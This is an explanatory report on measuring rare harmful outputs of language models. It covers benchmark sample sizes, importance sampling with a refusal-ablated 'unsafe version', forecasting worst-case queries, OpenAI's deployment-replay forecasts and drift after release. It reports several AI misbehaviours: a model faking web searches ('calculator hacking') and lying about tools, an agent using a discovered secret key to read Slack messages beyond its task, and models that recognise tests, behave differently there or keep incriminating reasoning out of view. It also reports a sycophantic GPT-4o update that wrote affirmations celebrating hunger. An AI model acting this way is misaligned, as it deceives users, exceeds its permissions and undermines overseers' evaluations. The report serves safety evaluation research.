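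Kaur checked eight widely used test suites against these requirements. Seven have enough prompts to test for a failure rate of one in 100, but even the largest, SafetyBench, has only 2,100, too few for one in 1,000. Comparing two models takes more prompts. An evaluator needs about 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 1%. An evaluator would detect that difference 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with SafetyBench. Kaur considered only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the audit doesn't show which suites have good prompts. Two of the eight aren't designed to provoke harmful answers. XSTest mainly measures over-refusal, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

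To measure a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, an evaluator needs about 300,000 answers. A developer can probably generate that many, but someone has to judge them. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about 300 harmless answers along with perhaps three dangerous ones, and a pharmacist will have to read them all to tell which are dangerous.

### Prompts that are too alike

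Finding 300,000 sufficiently different questions may be harder than judging the answers. Test writers often fill in templates, such as "How much of this drug can I take for that complaint?", and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Such prompts give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

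effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how strongly results from the same template agree, from 0 if they agree no more than results from different templates to 1 if they are always the same. With ten prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts. With 25 per template and the same ρ, they would be equivalent to about 153, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. These figures are approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the clustering directly for a published result.

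Several answers to the same prompt also tend to be alike. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a test with 328 prompts, four of which drew an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. The rate per answer, which is the one that matters to users, is therefore unknown. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, that rate could be anything from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%).

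This kind of omission seems to be common. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for clustering.

### Importance sampling

Counting is inefficient because almost every answer is harmless. *Importance sampling*, an established method in statistics, gets more information from each answer by sampling from a model that fails often:

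1. Make an unsafe version of the model.
2. Ask the unsafe version the same question many times and judge each answer.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely the original model was to write exactly that answer, and divide by how likely the unsafe version was to write it. This gives the answer's weight.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

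As a formula:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

For each of the k answers xᵢ, h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p is its probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. Evaluators can calculate p and q because a language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer.

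Suppose a patient asks the dose assistant how often to take methotrexate, and the assistant can give only three answers. The evaluator collects 100 answers from an unsafe version.

| Answer | Probability, original | Probability, unsafe version | Weight | Times seen in 100 | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week (correct) | 0.99999 | 0.4 | Not needed | 41 | 0 |
| Once a day | 0.000008 | 0.2 | 0.00004 | 21 | 0.00084 |
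| Twice a day | 0.000002 | 0.4 | 0.000005 | 38 | 0.00019 |

The weights add up to 0.00103, and dividing by the 100 answers gives an estimated failure rate of 1.03 in 100,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 100,000. The weights are necessary because the unsafe version increases the frequency of some failures more than others. It produces "once a day" 25,000 times as often as the original does, so each such answer counts as 1/25,000 of a failure. A hundred answers from the original would have had a 99.9% chance of containing no failures.

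In this example, the evaluator could read the failure rate from the second column. A real model can write far too many answers to list, so the evaluator has to sample them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made an unsafe version of a model without retraining it. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and partly removed it while the model was writing. Harmful answers stayed rare if they removed too little of the pattern, but if they removed too much, the unsafe version wrote answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimates became unstable. They used a tenth of the requests to find the best amount to remove.

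They also blended the two models' probabilities so that the unsafe version could write anything the original could. Otherwise, the estimate could miss a kind of harmful answer that only the original gives.

Angell and colleagues first measured how often five fairly small open models fail when someone repeats a harmful request. For each of 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks, they collected one answer with the model choosing the most likely word at every step, then 10,000 answers with the normal amount of randomness.

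| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's rate was only 17.9%, so false alarms were probably much rarer than one in 10,000, unless the judge made more mistakes on the other models' answers. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is therefore probably real.

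Importance sampling generally gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 answers are enough to estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000. They couldn't check estimates as low as one in 100,000 against ordinary sampling, because 10,000 ordinary answers would usually contain no such failure.

An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the rewording most likely to produce one. The pharmacy would therefore need to test many ways of asking about methotrexate.

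The method also requires access that developers have but outside testers rarely do. Angell and colleagues needed the model's parameters to create the unsafe version, and anyone using the formula needs the model's output probabilities. A tester who can only chat with a closed model has neither. The study did not test models that reason before answering or conversations of more than one turn. Extending the method to such conversations would require a simulated user, which would bring the problems that simulated patients had in the medical trial.

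### Forecasting from the worst queries

Users will send many queries that no evaluator has tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes a way to predict how bad the worst of these will be. The method starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being measured. Two queries may both have produced only refusals so far, even though this probability is one in a million for the first and one in 50 for the second. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set.

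Jones and colleagues found that this worst case grows in a fairly regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line:

log(share of queries that score at least s) = a × s + b

They forecast the worst of 100,000 queries by extending the line to where the share is one in 100,000 and converting the score at that point back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but it also allows other shapes.

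Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 in 100 each cause the failure with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Looking at queries ten times rarer has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, each further tenfold step shrinks it by a third of its remaining size, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries should then cause the failure about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

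To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Anthropic models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, a factor of about 50. If these results cover the same forecasts, the ones outside the factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

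Increasing the test from 100 requests to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can change its slope.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer therefore can't treat a forecast as an upper limit on the risk.

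Searching for one exact sentence also misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected many answers to each request and counted those that contained a key term. In cases where no request in the test succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. With importance sampling, such experiments could estimate the chance of any harmful answer from far fewer samples.

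The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. That may be reasonable for customers asking about doses, but less so for attackers, who change their approach when it fails. The forecasts of the worst query also stopped at 90,000 queries, and a popular chatbot gets far more than that in a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue beyond that point, but they haven't tested it.

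### When one failure can kill

Even an exact failure rate doesn't show how much harm the failures do. To account for severity, an evaluator can calculate the *expected harm* by multiplying the rate of each kind of harm by its severity score and adding up the results.

This average can hide deaths. Suppose that, per million answers, one version of the dose assistant makes 240 people mildly ill, and another makes ten people mildly ill and kills five. If a severe harm counts as much as 24 mild ones, as in the NOHARM benchmark, the first version scores 240 and the second scores 10 + (5 × 24) = 130. The second version looks safer, although hardly any patient would choose it. Counting a death as 1,000 mild harms would reverse the order, but more than 1,000 mild illnesses would still outweigh a death. The evaluator should therefore report deaths separately and set a limit for them that no reduction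 in mild harms can offset.

An average over queries can also be misleading, as with the two chatbots that each complied with 2% of single attempts. Jones and colleagues distinguish the *worst-query risk*, the highest chance of failure for any query in a set, from the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one answer in the set fails. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal answer, the worst-query risk is one in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one of those queries always fails and the rest never do, the average is the same, but both risks are 100%, and a patient who repeats the failing query to check the answer will get the same fatal answer.

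The evaluator also has to distinguish the worst plausible failure rate from the expected rate. After 300,000 answers with no failures, the worst plausible rate is one in 100,000, or ten failures a day for a system that gives a million answers a day. That rate is useful for judging how bad things could be, but it is too high as a best guess. If the evaluator started out treating every possible rate as equally likely, the expected rate would be about one in 300,000, or three failures a day.

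Winkler and colleagues warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of one risk can understate another. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using their average estimate of that rate, which also drew on expert knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%.

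Earlier knowledge can also reduce the upper limit. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, which reduced the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. A developer could make a similar assumption about a new version of a model. But the reduced limit would then depend mostly on that assumption, and a new version can behave quite differently from the last.

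More serious failures require more evidence of safety, and Kaur gives a formula for the amount. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and considers it equally likely that the model fails once in 100,000 answers or once in 200,000. The regulator would need about 920,000 answers without a failure to approve it. If releasing an unsafe model were 1,000 times as bad, the requirement would rise by only half, to about 1.4 million. Rarity has a larger effect, since the regulator would need ten times as many answers if both failure rates were ten times lower.

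For very rare failures, Kaur recommends using evidence other than ever larger benchmarks. The pharmacy could stop the assistant from giving any methotrexate dose and send those questions to a pharmacist. A patient would then get a wrong dose only if the assistant failed to recognise the question and also answered it wrongly. If it misses one methotrexate question in 500 and answers one in 200 of those wrongly, the combined rate is one in 100,000, but a few thousand questions are enough to measure each rate separately. The evaluator would have to measure the second rate on questions like those the assistant misses, since they may be unusually hard. Multiplying the upper limits for the two rates would overstate the risk because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes, the pessimism in each limit compounds.

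## Can harm rates be forecast from real conversations before release?

A developer can forecast some harm rates by taking past conversations with its current model and having the new model write the next answer. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation* and has published a detailed test of it. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate OpenAI later measured, but one was too low by a factor of 21. No user reads the replayed answers, so the method can forecast only what a model will write.

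### Why test prompts give poor forecasts

Ordinary users rarely type anything like a test prompt. Kaur compared attack prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from the queries, so running both doesn't bring a test much closer to ordinary use. The pharmacy's dose assistant could refuse every request in both benchmarks and still often confuse two children's painkillers. Kaur compared the prompts only with ordinary queries, so they may still resemble what attackers send.

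Prompts from real conversations don't help forecast harm rates if evaluators pick only the hard ones. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", real messages that drew bad answers from earlier models. GPT-5.1 gave disallowed answers to 15.9% of the prompts in the hate category. In real use, OpenAI found such content in 0.038% of the model's answers, about 400 times less often.

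### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
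4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model by the same instructions and compare the rates.

Suppose the pharmacy wants to replace the model behind its dose assistant. It runs 100,000 of last month's customer messages through the new model, choosing them at random so that it doesn't have to correct for unusually hard questions. In 12 cases the new model states a child's dose without asking for the child's weight, so the forecast is 12 such answers per 100,000. If the pharmacy then releases the model and counts 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5.

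### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as lying about the results of a web search. They made forecasts for three releases, but only those for GPT-5.4 were made before seeing the outcomes.

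The first test was whether replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. Nine of the content categories also had results from Challenging Prompts, and in 13 cases the real rate in one of these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the prompts could not show a change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4.

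The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were more mixed. The table shows six of the 20, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
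| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast. The simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would do it as often as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

Replay did not beat this no-change assumption in the test Williams and colleagues had planned, which covered all 20 behaviours. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They point out that replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do.

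A developer who saw a forecast well above or below the old rate could not be sure the rate would move in that direction. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by more than a factor of 1.5, and in three of those eight the rate moved the other way. The 12 correct predictions of direction came from comparing a replay of the old model with a replay of the new one, which is a better comparison because errors that affect both replays equally cancel out.

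The forecasts that beat Challenging Prompts also came too late to inform a real release decision. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these had no significant advantage over either the no-change assumption or Challenging Prompts. They improved the replay software after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the team then found errors in its figures for both comparisons. Correcting the errors weakened the result, though it is still statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They published all three sets of results.

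To find the cause of the largest errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference in rates had to come from the replay software. That difference accounted for most of the worst errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that the replay generated answers slightly differently from ChatGPT, and have since fixed this.

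### What the forecasts counted

OpenAI made the models, ran the replay and graded the answers, using GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The judge had the same instructions before and after release, which makes the comparison fair but also hides the judge's mistakes. If it misses half of all hateful answers both times, both measured rates will be half the true ones, and the forecast will still look accurate. False alarms could have a similar effect. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to both rates, more than the entire measured rate for some of these behaviours. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but a forecast that matches the outcome is not further evidence that the graders work.

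The sample also left out a lot of traffic. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well choose temporary chats for the questions that embarrass or frighten them. The pharmacy's assistant would probably be excluded too, as another company's product.

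The 20 behaviours also did not cover every harm. "Fabricated facts", for example, counts only statements that the model presents as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It would not count an honest mistake about a drug dose, or an answer that suggests bromide without a warning. A developer could add a category for such answers, but only after someone thought of the problem or the audit found it.

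There is some encouraging evidence that the audit can do this. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later replay showed that the audit would have caught it before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5, with two significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. The card gives a median error of a factor of 1.2, but that figure comes from replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so it measures how realistic the replay is, not how well it predicts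 a new model's behavior. One of the method's main advantages over an ordinary test is that forecasts can be checked after release, but OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or more carelessly if it decides that nothing in the test is real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural tests.

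Replay should make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its behaviour was being tested, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

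| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in tests for scheming or cheating |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

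Agents are harder to replay because they use tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. A judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the second model had only the basic setup. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the second model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool results, and had read-only access to the network.

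OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a less convincing replay of a newer model, using 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. In 34 tasks (0.063%), Astra took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

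But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Written awareness alone therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but awareness that it didn't write down might. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

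Even so, models seem less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than purpose-built ones. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

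### What outsiders can check

Companies keep users' conversations private, so outside evaluators can't replay them. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from OpenAI's private data.

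For deception and similar misbehaviour, forecasts were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. This rose to 4.0 when the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. Forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times as large. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in real use, although the conversations were much older than the model.

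For six behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, which covers only eight behaviours, including these six. The two figures probably average the errors in different ways, and a few very large errors may explain the figure of 37. Either way, WildChat is a poor guide to agents. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

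A forecast that is off by a factor of three or four is too inaccurate for setting a safety limit, but it may be good enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. Predicting which of two models will misbehave less is harder. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, predictions based on WildChat were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders can also use the same conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Another judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

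Outsiders still can't check whether any forecast came true. Only OpenAI could measure the errors in forecasts made from WildChat, because only OpenAI had the real rates. Nobody has shown that WildChat, a collection of old ChatGPT conversations, predicts the behaviour of another company's models equally well. A company could publish its forecasts before release and its measurements afterwards, but readers would have to trust the measurements. An independent auditor could run the frozen graders on the company's own computers and take away only the counts, which would keep the conversations private.

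### What replay cannot see

Replay misses the rarest harms. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it can't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, similar to importance sampling, but they haven't tried this yet.

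Replaying old conversations also gives little evidence about determined attackers. Those conversations contain attacks on the old model, and an attacker who gets a refusal from the new one will try something else. A more capable model may also attract requests that people didn't bother to send before. If the old model couldn't write a working exploit, few criminals will have asked it for one, so a replay would greatly understate misuse of the new model.

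Ordinary users will also react to the new model, but replay misses this because it stops after a single answer. All the earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model is more flattering, it might persuade a lonely user to rely on it over weeks of conversation, but each replay starts from wherever the old model had left that user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. For conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. It makes these users deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't forecast real ones.

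Finally, replay can't show what people do with an answer. A developer with the right grader could have forecast how often a chatbot would suggest bromide to someone who wanted to give up salt, but could not have forecast that a man would buy bromide and eat it for three months.

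## How do models and their use change after release, and how is the change noticed?

A chatbot's measured harm rate can change after release for reasons that no earlier test or replay could include. The developer may install a new version of the model, rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter or add a tool. These changes are called *model drift*. People may bring new kinds of questions, or criminals may find a new use for the chatbot, which is called *usage drift*. The evaluators may replace the judge that grades the answers. This is called *instrument drift*, and it can make the chatbot look more or less dangerous when nothing else has changed.

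### How a harm rate can double while the model stays the same

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are about medicine. It gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 medical conversations and one of every 100,000 others. Its overall rate is:

(2% × 1/1,000) + (98% × 1/100,000) ≈ 3 per 100,000

Word then spreads that the chatbot is good at explaining blood tests, and medical questions rise to 5% of conversations:

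(5% × 1/1,000) + (95% × 1/100,000) ≈ 6 per 100,000

The rate has doubled, although the chatbot answers every question exactly as it did before. Rerunning the pre-release tests would not reveal the problem.

Counting dangerous answers is a slow way to notice the change. Suppose an evaluator compares a random sample of conversations from each period. They want an 80% chance of detecting the doubling and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't risen. The usual approximation for the size of each sample is:

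n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 626,000 conversations from each period. These samples would contain about 19 dangerous answers before the change and 37 after it. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so smaller samples would often miss the difference.

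An evaluator needs about 460 conversations from each period to notice that medical questions have risen from 2% to 5%. An evaluator who tracks topics can therefore get a warning from less than a thousandth of the data, as long as they already know which topics are dangerous.

Instrument drift can look like a real increase in dangerous answers. If a judge that catches 60% of them is replaced by one that catches 90%, the measured rate rises by half even if the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out in a comparison over time, but only if they stay the same. A company that upgrades its judge can have the old and new ones grade the same stored answers, unless it has deleted them to protect users' privacy.

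An evaluator who sees the rate double can check each explanation separately. They can ask the old and new versions of the system the same set of questions, compare the mix of topics in the two periods, and regrade old answers with the new judge.

### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Both versions are long out of date, but the study is still a useful example of how much an update can change a model's behavior.

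| What GPT-4 did | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered them when the researchers added a popular jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Gave an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that worked exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that worked once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

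Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In the clearest example, the June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running, but the programs were more often correct than before.

The evidence on prime numbers is less clear. The first version of the study asked only about primes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the study and still found the drop shown in the table. Both results may be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450.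 The June version also no longer followed requests to work through the problem step by step, so it may have kept an ability that it had stopped using.

The distinction makes little difference to people who rely on the model, because they encounter only its behaviour. The June version handled dangerous requests more safely, but it could also break software that worked in March. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, described how developers come to trust a model's behaviour and then find that their application has started misbehaving.

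### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A harmful change can pass a company's tests, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

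The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of them rewarded the model during training according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and released the update.

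The A/B test involved real users but measured the wrong thing, since people tend to like flattery, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered the complaints that followed. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Complaints exposed the problem quickly because the change was obvious to many people. They would be much less likely to expose a wrong drug dose that appears once in 100,000 answers, since the patient may not know it is wrong.

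OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even without exact measurements of them. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not proactively announced it.

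The mistake was more serious because the way people used ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI said people had started using it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. A flattering model can do more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone debugging a spreadsheet.

### Rerunning tests and sampling conversations

The simplest way to notice model drift is to ask the model the same questions on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT every day and every month, using questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Companies that build on someone else's model have particular reason to do this, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful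 behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so evaluators first need to know how much. Kaplan recommends a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same version. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they ran their opinion survey twice on each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain.

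A model's average score can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes corrected mistakes and others introduced new ones. Evaluators should therefore compare answers question by question, especially where an error could injure someone.

Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether a test would detect the effect. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. With reasoning on, it looked no worse than a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns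 it off to save money could therefore expose users to a problem that its tests missed. Kaplan damaged the models deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

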